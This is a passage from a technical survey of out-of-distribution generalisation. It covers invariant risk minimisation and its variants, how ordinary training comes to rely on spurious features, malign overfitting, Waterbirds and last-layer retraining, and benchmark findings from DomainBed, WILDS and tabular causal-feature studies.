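Requiring equal risk therefore leads a predictor to use the cause if the noise in the effect changes, and the effect if the noise in the target changes. If both change, no predictor has equal risk across environments, not even a constant. The original IRM example belongs to the row in which v₁ and v_Y change, since σ² sets both. In that example, V-REx with a large enough penalty would use X₂ as its prediction, with a risk of exactly 1 in both training environments. If an intervention fixed X₂ at k, the risk would be 20 + k² at σ² = 10.

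IRM selects the cause in more of these cases, but it also works only if the right variances change. If the training data show that no useful predictor has equal risks, the assumption behind V-REx has failed. The data cannot confirm the assumption, however, because in the original example a predictor based on the effect has exactly equal risks.

### When the invariant features determine the label

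In Colored MNIST, colour provides some information about which labels the makers of the dataset flipped, so it helps predict the label even when the digit is known. In many real datasets, a feature like colour would not add information in this way. If people label animals by their shape, for example, the background adds no information once the shape is clear. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call invariant features "fully informative" in this case and prove that invariance alone is then insufficient for classification.

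They illustrate this with a label equal to an invariant bit, and another bit that usually agrees with it. Consider the rule that predicts 1 when

(invariant bit) + 0.5 × (other bit) ≥ 0.75.

This rule makes no errors on any combination of two bits, so it is optimal in every training environment. It therefore meets the IRM constraint, even though it gives weight to the other feature. If that feature takes the value 4 in a new environment, the rule always predicts 1. Adding training environments of the same kind would not help, because the rule is optimal in all of them too.

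The general model uses a linear boundary on the invariant features to assign the labels, then flips each label with the same probability q in every environment. The features themselves may change freely. Ahuja and colleagues assume that the invariant features in training are bounded and leave a gap around the boundary. Whether a learner can succeed then depends on which feature values the training data cover:

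| Test values that also occur in training | ERM and IRM | IRM with an information bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | No guarantee is possible | No guarantee is possible |
| Values of the invariant features | Fail | Succeeds, with a further condition |
| Combinations of all the features | Succeed | Succeeds |

The result in the first row differs from that for linear regression, where IRM can extrapolate to invariant features of any size. In classification, slightly different boundaries can lie within the gap and fit the training data equally well, but they may classify new examples differently. In the last row, a classifier can rely on environment-dependent features without harm, because it already classifies every test input as well as possible.

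The middle row shows why the repair is needed. The repair, IB-IRM, uses an information bottleneck, which favours representations that keep as little information about the input as possible. It selects the invariant predictor whose output has the lowest entropy, a measure of unpredictability, from those with training error below a threshold.

The further condition is that, in training, the environment-dependent features equal a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded noise W with mean zero. The output of any linear classifier is then a function of the invariant features plus a multiple of W. If W is independent of the invariant features and the output has the correct sign for every value of W, the sign remains correct when W is set to its mean, zero. Removing W also lowers the output's entropy, so the bottleneck removes the classifier's reliance on the environment-dependent features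 without increasing the error.

In practice, the method penalises the variance of the output, because entropy is hard to optimise and a given variance limits how large it can be. Ahuja and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks, including a classification task with fully informative features and a regression task without them:

| Method | Classification error, 3 environments | Classification error, 6 environments | Mean squared error in regression, 3 environments |
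|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.42 | 0.37 | 13.36 |
| IRM | 0.45 | 0.46 | 11.15 |
| ERM with bottleneck | 0.00 | 0.02 | 12.96 |
| IRM with bottleneck | 0.00 | 0.43 | 11.68 |

The bottleneck solved the classification task, and the invariance penalty helped with the regression task. Ahuja and colleagues recommend combining them when nobody knows which case applies. But the combination lost almost all of its advantage in classification when the number of environments rose from three to six, so it is not a safe default. Nobody can check from the data whether the invariant features are fully informative without knowing which features are invariant. And only test data can show whether the training data cover the values that will occur later.

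### A counterexample to the bottleneck

The bottleneck can also select the wrong feature. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give an example in which the invariant feature is equally likely to be −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4, and the label is 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A second feature depends on the label:

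| Environment | Second feature when the label is 1 | Second feature when the label is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 1 | −1 |
| Second training environment | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Test environment | −1 | 1 |

The sign of the second feature predicts every training label, so a classifier based on it meets the invariance constraint. Within each environment, the second feature takes two values and has an entropy of 1 bit, while the invariant feature takes six values and has an entropy of about 2.6 bits. IB-IRM therefore selects the second feature and gets every test prediction wrong, for a test error of 1. The invariant feature takes the same values in all three environments, so the example meets the requirement in the middle row of the table of coverage. It violates only the further condition, because the second feature is a function of the label instead of a noisy linear function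 of the invariant feature.

In another of their examples, the second feature is −2 throughout one training environment and 2 throughout the other. The invariant feature is the second feature plus or minus 1, so every label is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. This resembles the problem that Guo and colleagues describe, because the environment determines both the label and the misleading second feature. IB-IRM again selects the second feature, and its test error is 0.5.

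Deng and Jia prove that this failure occurs whenever a linear boundary on the environment-dependent features separates the training labels and these features have lower entropy than the invariant ones in each environment. Such a boundary is easy to find in high dimensions. They argue that one probably exists if the label produces the environment-dependent features and there are fewer than half as many training environments as these features. With 100 such features, the failure might still occur with 49 environments.

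Their repair requires new labels. The algorithm first trains a classifier with the bottleneck and identifies the part of the input it uses. It then makes two copies of one example, setting that part to a large negative value in one and a large positive value in the other, and leaves the rest unchanged. A person labels both copies. If the labels match, the algorithm discards that part of the input and repeats the process on the rest. If they differ, it keeps the classifier. In the counterexample, the first round finds the second feature. The two labels match, so the algorithm discards that feature and can find the invariant feature in the next round.

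This works with a single training environment because the altered examples provide the information that would otherwise come from differences between environments. The method assumes that the features are mixed linearly in the input and that a person can label the altered examples. The second assumption may fail for photographs, where setting some linear combination of pixels to an extreme value could produce an image that nobody can recognise. Unlike the other assumptions, this second one is easy to check by showing people the altered examples.

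On a simulated task of this kind with three training environments, the method made no errors, while IB-IRM had an error rate of 33%, ERM 40% and IRM 50%. On Colored MNIST, the method reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 43.8% for IB-IRM and 20.4% for IRM. This second comparison is less convincing because Arjovsky and colleagues reported 66.9% for IRM with the same rates of disagreement. However, Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky's group chose IRM's settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment.

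### Invariance of a coding rate

A version of invariance from September 2026 fails for a different reason. Maximal coding rate reduction is a method for training representations so that each class occupies its own compact region and the classes lie far apart. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, examine whether good scores on this objective imply accurate predictions in new environments. For two equally common classes, the objective is

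½ log det(I + aM) − ¼ log det(I + aM₀) − ¼ log det(I + aM₁).

M is the average of zzᵀ over all representations z, M₀ and M₁ are the same averages within each class, and the constant a sets the precision of the code. The first term rewards spreading the data out, and the other two reward keeping each class compact.

Zhou and colleagues use a variant of the two-bit model in which the first bit always equals the label and the second disagrees with it at a rate δ. An encoder that uses only the second bit maps its two values to two perpendicular directions. Its score falls short of the maximum by

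½ log(1 + a²δ(1 − δ)/(1 + a)).

This shortfall is the same for δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 1% in training and 99% at test time, the classifier's error rises from 1% to 99%, but the score does not change because the classes remain equally far apart. With a = 8, the score is about 0.48 in both environments, close to the maximum of 0.51.

Zhou and colleagues then add a requirement, modelled on IRM, that a single linear transformation of the representation maximise the score in every training environment. The encoder based on the second bit satisfies this requirement exactly, because any transformation that keeps the two directions perpendicular is optimal for every value of δ. At δ = ½, all other permitted transformations are optimal too.

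If δ differs between the training environments, IRM would reject this encoder, because the probability of each label given the second bit differs too. V-REx would also reject it, because the error equals δ. The result therefore does not count against IRM itself. The coding objective does not detect the difference because it measures only how well the classes are separated, not which label belongs to which direction.

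The failure also concerns nearly optimal representations. When δ is above zero in training, the encoder based on the first bit has a strictly higher score, and every exact optimum allows perfect prediction in the test environment. An exact optimum can fail only if δ is zero throughout training, in which case the two bits are always equal and no learner could identify the stable one. Zhou and colleagues do not establish whether gradient descent would find the bad encoder.

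In a suggestive experiment on the Waterbirds dataset, they trained a network on pictures in which 95% of the birds of each kind had the matching background, then tested it on birds with the opposite background. It classified 57.1% of the land birds correctly but only 10.9% of the water birds.

One proposed repair is to guarantee accuracy by limiting how much the distribution of the representation changes within each class. If the label frequencies stay the same and no event's probability within either class changes by more than ρ, the error of a fixed classifier changes by at most ρ. In the reversal, which raises the error from 1% to 99%, ρ is 0.98, so the upper bound on the test error is 99%, the same as the actual error. The guarantee is useful only when ρ is small, and measuring ρ for a new environment requires labelled data from it.

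## 2020 onwards: why ordinary training comes to rely on features that change

In the two-bit model, ordinary training uses the environment-dependent bit because that bit adds information about the label. In the cow pictures, however, the animal's shape is enough to determine the label, so a network could ignore the background without losing any training accuracy. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) identifies two reasons why linear classifiers trained with ERM still use features like the background.

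They studied tasks that should be easy, in which the invariant features determine the label and have the same distribution in every environment. The environment-dependent feature, or shortcut, takes only two values in training and is independent of the invariant features once the label is fixed. The learner also receives the two kinds of feature separately, not mixed as in an image.

In the simplest such task, the label is +1 or −1, the invariant feature always equals it, and the shortcut equals it in, say, 90% of training examples. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example an output with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. With weight w on the invariant feature and s on the shortcut, this requires w + s ≥ 1 for the majority of examples and w − s ≥ 1 for the minority, where the shortcut is wrong. The smallest solution is w = 1 and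 s = 0, so this classifier ignores the shortcut despite its strong correlation with the label.

### Geometric skew

Real data differ from this task because some examples are harder to classify than others. Let a be the smallest norm (length of the weight vector) with which the invariant features alone can fit all the training examples. Let m be the smallest norm with which they can fit only the minority examples, while keeping the rest on the right side of the boundary. A small minority contains few hard examples, so m can be much smaller than a. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a geometric skew.

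Because of the gap, a predictor can have a smaller norm if it uses the shortcut. If the shortcut has a weight of 1, the majority examples already have the required output. For the minority examples, the shortcut shifts the output by 1 in the wrong direction, so the invariant features must supply an output of 2, which requires a norm of 2m. The total norm is √(1 + 4m²), which is far below a if m is small.

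The same comparison gives a lower bound on s. If s is below 1, the invariant features must supply at least 1 − s on the majority examples. When these are as hard to fit as the whole dataset, this takes a norm of at least (1 − s)a, so

s ≥ 1 − √(1 + 4m²)/a.

The informal version of the theorem in the paper is looser, but also includes an upper bound:

1 − 2√(m/a) ≤ s ≤ a/m − 1.

The upper bound is near zero when m is close to a, so without a geometric skew the shortcut gets little weight.

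For example, suppose the invariant feature is ±1 for a clear picture of an animal and ±0.1 for an obscured one, and that 10% of pictures are obscured on either background. The training set has 495 pictures with the usual background and 5 with the unusual one. There is a 59% chance that all five are clear. In that case a = 10 and m = 1 (assuming that the five include both animals), and the classifier must satisfy

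0.1w + s ≥ 1 and w − s ≥ 1.

The smallest solution is w = 1.82 and s = 0.82, with a norm of 2.0 instead of 10. The first bound above gives s ≥ 0.78, and the looser one gives s ≥ 0.37.

When the background of every picture is swapped, a clear picture still has an output of at least 1.82 − 0.82 = 1 in the right direction. An obscured picture that had the usual background now has an output of 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64, so the classifier gets it wrong. The swap changes the answer on 10% of pictures, and the error rate before the swap is 0.1%. By the classification bound from reliance, the test error is at least 9.9%, and here it is exactly 9.9%. A rule that used only the animal's shape would make no errors. A single obscured picture among the five would have raised m to 10 and reduced s to zero.

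In experiments with MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm needed to fit the data grows with the number of examples. They do not prove that this must happen, but suspect it happens because larger samples contain rarer and harder cases.

One of their experiments shows that a geometric skew can lower accuracy even when the obvious shortcut, here a colour tint, is unrelated to the label. They tinted pictures of cats and dogs blue or green, regardless of the animal. Only about 20 of the 18,000 training pictures were green, while all the test pictures were green. The accuracy of a standard image network fell by roughly 20% or more. They attribute the drop to the difference between the blue and green channels. Blue minus green is a copy of the picture when the tint is blue and a negative of it when the tint is green, so a classifier that uses this difference works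 on nearly all the training pictures but fails on the green ones. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training pictures were green.

### Statistical skew

Networks learn by gradient descent, which reaches the maximum-margin classifier only in the limit, if at all. In the simplest task above, where that classifier ignores the shortcut, Nagarajan and colleagues solved the equations of gradient descent exactly for the exponential loss. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a share p of the training examples, the weights after training time t satisfy

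w + s = ln(1 + 2pt) and w − s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

Training time is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The ratio s/w then falls as follows:

| Training time t | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

At the start, all the examples have the same loss, so gradient descent moves the weights towards the average correlation with the label, which is 2p − 1 for the shortcut. Once the outputs are large, the loss and its gradient are tiny, so the weights change slowly. Gradient descent never reduces the shortcut's weight in this example. At p = 0.9 the weight rises towards 1.10 and levels off, while w grows with the logarithm of time and gradually outweighs it. For easy tasks generally, the paper proves that the shortcut's relative contribution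 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, with a larger constant when the correlation is stronger.

Since s stays below w, reversing the shortcut causes no errors here as long as both features keep their training sizes. To flip the prediction at p = 0.9 and t = 100, the reversed shortcut must also be about 3.8 times as large as in training. At p = 0.99, 1.5 times is enough.

To separate this effect from the geometric one in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of each training image, one whose shortcut matched the label and one whose shortcut did not. They then duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no harder examples, so they cannot create a geometric skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were nevertheless more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

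### Malign overfitting

Adding an invariance penalty may not help a network that is large enough to fit its training data exactly. Exact fitting, or interpolation, often does little harm on new data from the same environment, a phenomenon researchers call benign overfitting. But Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that interpolation can rule out invariance.

Their inputs have d components and depend on a label y of +1 or −1:

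x = y(μ_c + θμ_s) + noise, with variance σ² in each component.

The vector μ_c is the invariant signal, and μ_s is a perpendicular signal whose strength and sign, given by θ, vary between environments. The training data contain N₁ examples from an environment with θ₁ = 1 and N₂ from one with a different value θ₂, and they record which environment each example came from. The worst-case error is the largest error rate over all θ between −1 and 1.

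The theorem applies to any sample sizes above 65, any target error ε above zero and any margin γ up to 1/(4√N), where N = N₁ + N₂. The margin is the distance of the training examples from the boundary, divided by σ√d, which is roughly the length of an input. If θ₂ is above −N₁γ/√(288N₂), there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension d > N for which each of these statements holds with a probability of at least 99%:

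- A two-stage algorithm finds a linear classifier with a worst-case error below ε.
- The average of yx over the training data gives a classifier that fits every example with a margin above 1/(4√N).
- If the directions of μ_c and μ_s are random, any classifier learned from the data that fits every example with margin γ has a worst-case error of at least 50%.

When ε is small enough, the invariant classifier with weights μ_c also fits the training data, but no learning rule can reliably distinguish it from the many other classifiers that fit. In such a high dimension, the noise in one example is almost perpendicular to the noise in any other. To fit an example, a classifier must therefore in effect include a positive multiple of that example in its weights. Every example from the first environment also contains μ_s, so the weights point at least as far along μ_s as along μ_c. At θ = −1, the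 environment-dependent signal then cancels or outweighs the invariant one.

The remedy splits the data from each environment in half and proceeds in two stages:

1. Use one half to compute the average of yx in each environment, which gives the classifiers w₁ and w₂.
2. Use the other half to choose two numbers, v₁ and v₂, and predict with v₁w₁ + v₂w₂. The choice must give positive examples the same average output in both environments.

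Each wₑ is roughly μ_c + θₑμ_s plus noise, so with enough data the requirement becomes v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0. If θ₁ is 1 and θ₂ is ½, the algorithm can use v₁ = −½ and v₂ = 1, which cancels μ_s and keeps half of μ_c. Because v₁ is negative, under the theorem's conditions the classifier misclassifies the examples that produced w₁, so a method that must fit all the training data could not choose it. The second stage fits only two numbers, which is too few to get around the requirement by fitting individual examples.

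The theorem shows only that such problems exist, not that every linear problem behaves this way. In the proof, the dimension is at least proportional to N², and the invariant signal is weaker than the environment-dependent one, sometimes much weaker. The proof also requires a positive margin, which can be arbitrarily small.

In simulations with 800 examples at θ = 1 and 100 at θ = 0, Wald and colleagues tested five methods for learning invariant predictors, including IRMv1. All five had better worst-case accuracy than ERM in low dimensions, but as the dimension grew, they fitted the training data perfectly and lost this advantage. IRMv1 became almost identical to ERM, while the two-stage algorithm remained accurate. IRMv1 has an additional weakness when a classifier can fit the data perfectly, because scaling up the classifier's outputs then drives both the logistic loss and its derivative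 towards zero in every environment. The penalty therefore disappears whichever features the classifier uses.

### Waterbirds and worst-group training

The standard test of these ideas on images is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues built in 2019 by pasting photographs of water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land. The two combinations in which bird and background match have 3,498 and 1,057 training images, and the two mismatched ones have 184 and 56. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination where the classifier is least accurate.

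Sagawa and colleagues also introduced group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises a smoothed version of the largest loss over the four groups. Worst-environment training can only reweight whole environments, whereas group DRO can reweight each combination of label and background. Giving all four combinations equal weight, for instance, would remove the correlation between bird and background. But the method requires a background label for every training image, and it has little effect when a network fits all the images, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Group DRO was one of the five methods whose performance fell to the level of ERM in the simulations.

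Wald and colleagues found a similar threshold on Waterbirds, using linear classifiers on random features computed from a pretrained network. They added a penalty for missing birds of the positive class more often on one background than on the other. The penalty reduced this gap until the classifier had about 1,000 features. Beyond that, the classifier could fit the training data exactly and the penalty stopped working. With two-stage training, the penalty reduced the gap by an average of 20% regardless of the number of features. Both stages used the same images, so the benefit came from fitting only two numbers in the second stage, not from fresh data.

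### Retraining the last layer

A network that fails on mismatched backgrounds might never have learned what the birds look like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. They used ERM to train networks that already had experience of ordinary photographs from ImageNet, and measured worst-group accuracy:

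| Training images | Tested with backgrounds (%) | Tested on grey (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network that had never seen a mismatched bird reached 94.0% on images without backgrounds. It had learned the features of the birds almost as well as a network trained on balanced data, but its output gave the background too much weight. The network's output for a whole image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird and the background separately.

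The network in the bottom row was trained on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned any link between background and label from Waterbirds. Yet its worst-group accuracy on images with backgrounds was only 75.2%, about the same as in the 95% case. A low score on mismatched images can therefore come from unfamiliar backgrounds that confuse the network, as well as from a learned link between background and label, which is the usual explanation.

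If the features are good and only their weights are wrong, changing the weights should be enough. Last-layer retraining freezes all of the network except the final linear layer, then refits that layer by logistic regression on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues report that this matched or outperformed the best existing methods on standard benchmarks with a fraction of the computation. Refitting on held-out images worked much better than reusing training images, which fits the theory of malign overfitting, because the network had already fitted the training images. Wang and colleagues' gains on Waterbirds also came from fitting a new classifier to the features of an ERM-trained network.

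The method does not solve domain generalisation, because someone has to know what the shortcut is and collect labelled examples that break it. The useful features can also be missing from the network. In another experiment, the top half of each image showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to recognise. When the top digit always matched the label in training, networks got every image in their worst group wrong. New linear classifiers could still recover the label from the networks' features if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise than the top digit.

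### Adding examples that break the shortcut

Instead of retraining the last layer, one could add the examples that break the shortcut to the ordinary training data. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, show that ERM then continues to rely on the shortcut. In their linear model, the learner predicts Y from two measurements. C is Y plus noise in all the data. S measures an effect of Y, but in a share β of the training examples an intervention has set this effect to an unrelated value. The weight that ERM gives to S is proportional to

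(1 − β) × (variance of the noise in C),

up to a factor that is never zero. It disappears only if every training example is interventional or if C has no noise.

With all variances equal to 1, the weight is (1 − β)/(4 − (1 − β)²):

| Share of interventional examples | Weight on S | Squared error on interventional data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.69 |
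| 50% | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

Adding a few interventional examples to the training data barely changes the predictor. Some reliance on S gives the lowest average error on the mixture, which is what ERM minimises. At β = 50%, the ERM predictor's error on ordinary data is 0.40, compared with 0.50 for the best rule that uses only C. Relying on S does harm only if interventional cases are more common after training than during it.

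If C has no noise, this reason for using S disappears, but a network may still rely on it. Sreekumar and Boddeti tested this on points arranged like a windmill, where the target determines the blade and a second variable the distance from the centre. The position of a point determines both variables, but the twisted blades make the target harder to read. The second variable always equals the target in ordinary data and is random in interventional data. These were the accuracies on interventional data for networks trained on 40,000 points:

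| Method | 1% interventional (%) | 50% interventional (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.2 | 76.9 |
| ERM, both kinds of data weighted equally | 70.2 | 73.7 |
| IRMv1 | 71.8 | 78.2 |
| Group DRO | 71.9 | 80.1 |
| Independence penalty, both kinds weighted equally | 78.4 | 88.5 |

Even when half the points were interventional, ERM's accuracy was 18% lower on interventional data than on ordinary data. Group DRO's accuracy was only 2% lower, so most of its remaining errors must have had another cause, such as the difficulty of the boundary.

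The last row is the researchers' own method. On interventional examples, it penalises any statistical dependence between the features used to predict the target and those used to predict the second variable. This requires knowing which examples are interventional and which variable the intervention changed. Part of the improvement may come from the number of features used, because the networks trained with the penalty used two for each prediction while the ERM networks used one.

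## 2020–2026: what tests on real data found

Relying on an environment-dependent feature lowers accuracy only if the feature changes enough after training. The two-bit model, with its original rates of disagreement (25% for the first bit, and 10% and 20% in training for the second), shows how much is enough. If the second bit disagrees with the label at a rate b in the test environment, the ERM predictor has a loss (half the squared error) of

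0.065 + 1.023b.

The rule that uses only the first bit has a loss of 0.375 for every b, so ERM has a lower loss until b reaches about 0.30. ERM has a lower error rate only until b reaches 0.25, because its predictions always follow the second bit.

ERM performs better than the other predictor at values of b between 5% and 20%, but worse at 90%. Averaging over test environments can hide this failure. The ERM loss is a linear function of b, so its average over several environments depends only on the average of b. With nine environments at 20% and one at 90%, b averages 27% and ERM has the lower average loss, 0.341, although its loss in the tenth environment is 0.985.

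### DomainBed

By 2020, there were dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but researchers had tested them with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote DomainBed, software that runs every method under the same conditions, and used it to train 45,900 networks. They compared ERM with eight other methods, including IRM, group DRO and several that match the distributions of representations. Two of their seven image datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST (whose environments differ in the angle of the digits), are artificial. The other five include the wildlife-camera pictures of Beery and colleagues, and PACS, which combines photographs with cartoons and pictures in other styles.

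For each dataset, they held out one environment at a time for testing and trained on the rest. Each method got 20 random choices of settings, such as the learning rate and the weight on IRM's penalty. They then chose among the 20 by three rules:

- Training validation picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments.
- Leave-one-out holds back each training environment in turn and picks the settings that do best on the environments held back.
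- The oracle rule picks the network with the highest accuracy on examples from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid benchmark, because a learner in domain generalisation has no such examples.

The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Selection rule | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Best method, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
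|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any rule. IRM's small lead under the oracle rule comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM averages 70.7% and IRM about 69%.

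The two-bit model explains the Colored MNIST scores well. Colour disagrees with the label 10%, 20% and 90% of the time in the three environments. When the 90% environment is the test environment, ERM learns to predict from colour and gets 10% right. When either of the others is the test environment, colour disagrees with the label in about half of the pooled training data, so ERM has to use the digit's shape and can get 75% right. These three accuracies average 53.3%, close to the measured 52.0%.

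IRM did no better under training validation because that rule favours networks that follow colour in the one case where colour is misleading. In that case, they score 85% on the validation examples, while networks that follow shape score 75%. IRM reached 70.2% under the oracle rule, so its penalty could produce a nearly invariant predictor, but finding the right settings required data from the test environment.

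Leave-one-out probably did worst because it can favour networks that learn nothing. If the test environment is the one with 10% disagreement, a network that learns to follow colour in one of the remaining environments gets at most 20% right on the other, whereas guessing gets 50%. Guessing in two of the three test environments and following colour in the third would average 36.7%, close to both scores in the table.

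The results on the other six datasets are less surprising. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in these datasets, unlike in Colored MNIST, a change of environment alters the images but probably not the correct label for a given image. In theory, IRM has little advantage over ERM under this kind of change, known as covariate shift.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ERM was also stronger than earlier ones, reaching 85.7% on PACS, where the best published result they found was 84.5%. They suspect that a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation explain the improvement. Augmentation trains the network on randomly altered copies of the images, for example with changed colours, and they describe it as a way of removing features. Ordinary training with augmentation therefore already includes some human knowledge about which features not to trust.

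These results are for the methods and networks of 2020, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not rule out that some method could improve on ERM. They also doubted whether some of the tasks were realistic, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons could label a few cartoons.

### Accuracy on the line

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected datasets, including wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue slides, with distribution shifts that occur in practice. According to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, *WILDS* found no consistent advantage for invariant risk minimisation (IRM) over ordinary training on these data.

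Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared large numbers of models by plotting their accuracy in the training environment against their accuracy in a new one. The points lay close to a line for variants of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for the satellite and wildlife images from WILDS. Models that were more accurate before the shift were also more accurate after it, across different architectures, settings, training times and amounts of data. The correlation was weaker for the WILDS tissue slides and for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) notes that several earlier benchmarks had shown the same linear pattern.

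This seems to conflict with the lower bound from reliance, which is that test error is at least r minus the training error, where r is the share of changed answers. For a given r, the minimum test error rises as training error falls, but Miller and colleagues found that the two errors fell together.

Both can be true, as a family of classifiers for the two-bit model shows. Each follows the second bit on a share c of inputs and guesses on the rest, with a higher c for the better-trained classifiers. Over the pooled training data, where the second bit disagrees with the label 15% of the time, their accuracy is 0.5 + 0.35c. In the test environment it is 0.5 + (0.5 − b)c. The points for all these classifiers lie exactly on a line with slope (0.5 − b)/0.35:

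| Second bit's disagreement at test time | Slope of the line | Test accuracy of the best classifier in the family (%) | Test accuracy using only the first bit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.86 | 80 | 75 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 70 | 75 |
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 75 |
| 90% | −1.14 | 10 | 75 |

At 30%, classifiers in the family with higher training accuracy still have higher test accuracy, but they all depend entirely on the unstable bit, and the best of them does worse than the invariant rule. The invariant rule has a training accuracy of 75%. A classifier in the family with the same training accuracy gets only 64% right at test time, so the invariant rule lies well above the line. A study that left out the invariant rule would not have shown that such a predictor was possible.

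The slope becomes negative when b is above 50%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that a negative correlation can also result from noisy labels combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label. They prove a lower bound on the test error of linear classifiers in such cases. To fit wrongly labelled examples, a classifier may have to give nuisance features some weight, as in malign overfitting. Suppose it gives a weight of 1 to a signal of +1 or −1, and 0.1 to each of 100 nuisance features that stay near zero in training. If each nuisance feature rises by 0.2 in a new environment, every output rises by 2, and the classifier labels all the negative examples positive.

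A benchmark can reveal harmful reliance only if the shift is large enough to reverse the ranking of predictors. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and cites a condition for the reversal of spurious correlations that Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo discussed in 2024. In the two-bit family, the invariant rule has the higher accuracy only when the slope is below 0.71, which corresponds to b = 25%. With a steeper line, the benchmark could not reward invariance, however many models it included. The threshold depends on how noisy the invariant feature is, which nobody knows for most real datasets, so the slope alone does not show whether a benchmark is suitable.

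### Causal features in tables of data

Tables of survey answers or medical records allow a more direct test of causal prediction, because each column has a meaning. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), studied 16 classification tasks, such as predicting whether someone has diabetes, has a high income or will die in hospital. Using published research and expert advice, they sorted the columns of each table by their relation to the target:

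- Causal features almost certainly influence the target, and influence in the other direction is hard to argue for. For diabetes, these include education and former smoking.
- Arguably causal features include all the causal ones and any others that plausibly influence the target, even if the target may also influence them. Obesity and diet are examples.
- Anti-causal features are effects of the target, such as high blood pressure. Nastl and Hardt identified some in five of the tasks.

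Researchers trained about 42,000 models on 16 tasks, ranging from decision-tree ensembles to neural networks, and selected among them by accuracy on validation data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, the predictors that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new environments, within statistical error. Predictors that used the arguably causal features were likewise at least as accurate as those that used only the causal features in all 16. In 7 tasks, the predictors that used only causal features did little more than predict the more common label.

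Causal features did not protect against the loss of accuracy between environments either. The loss was significantly smaller with all features than with causal ones in 7 tasks. It was smaller with causal features in only one task, predicting hospital deaths, where the causal predictor predicted the same outcome for nearly everyone.

In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environments, even though predictors that used only the anti-causal features did extremely badly there in two of those tasks. On the eight tasks with enough training environments to run IRM, REx and similar methods, these methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified any causes in only one of six tasks.

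The results do not seem to depend on a few mistakes in sorting the features. Nastl and Hardt tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task, and almost none did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions were all in one task, predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. In that task, removing the column for the skill the question tested raised accuracy in the new environment, even though the skill is clearly a cause of the outcome.

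However, the comparison puts the causal features at a severe disadvantage. For hospital deaths, it compares 5 causal columns with the full set of 7,491, and the strict definition of a causal feature excludes many likely causes. The minimax theorem assumes that the predictor has a set of inputs with a stable relation to the target, and a small selection of the causes may not be such a set.

Machlanski and colleagues argue that this assumption fails in the data. In three tasks where the causal predictors did much worse, they found that many features classed as causal were among those with the least stable relation to the target. In the income task, these included place of birth and race. Many features not classed as causal were almost perfectly stable. The instability suggests either that Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or that hidden causes varied between environments, as in the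 earlier example with a hidden cause and a proxy. Either would explain why using all the features worked better.

They also give a simulated example in which the causal predictor wins. The target is

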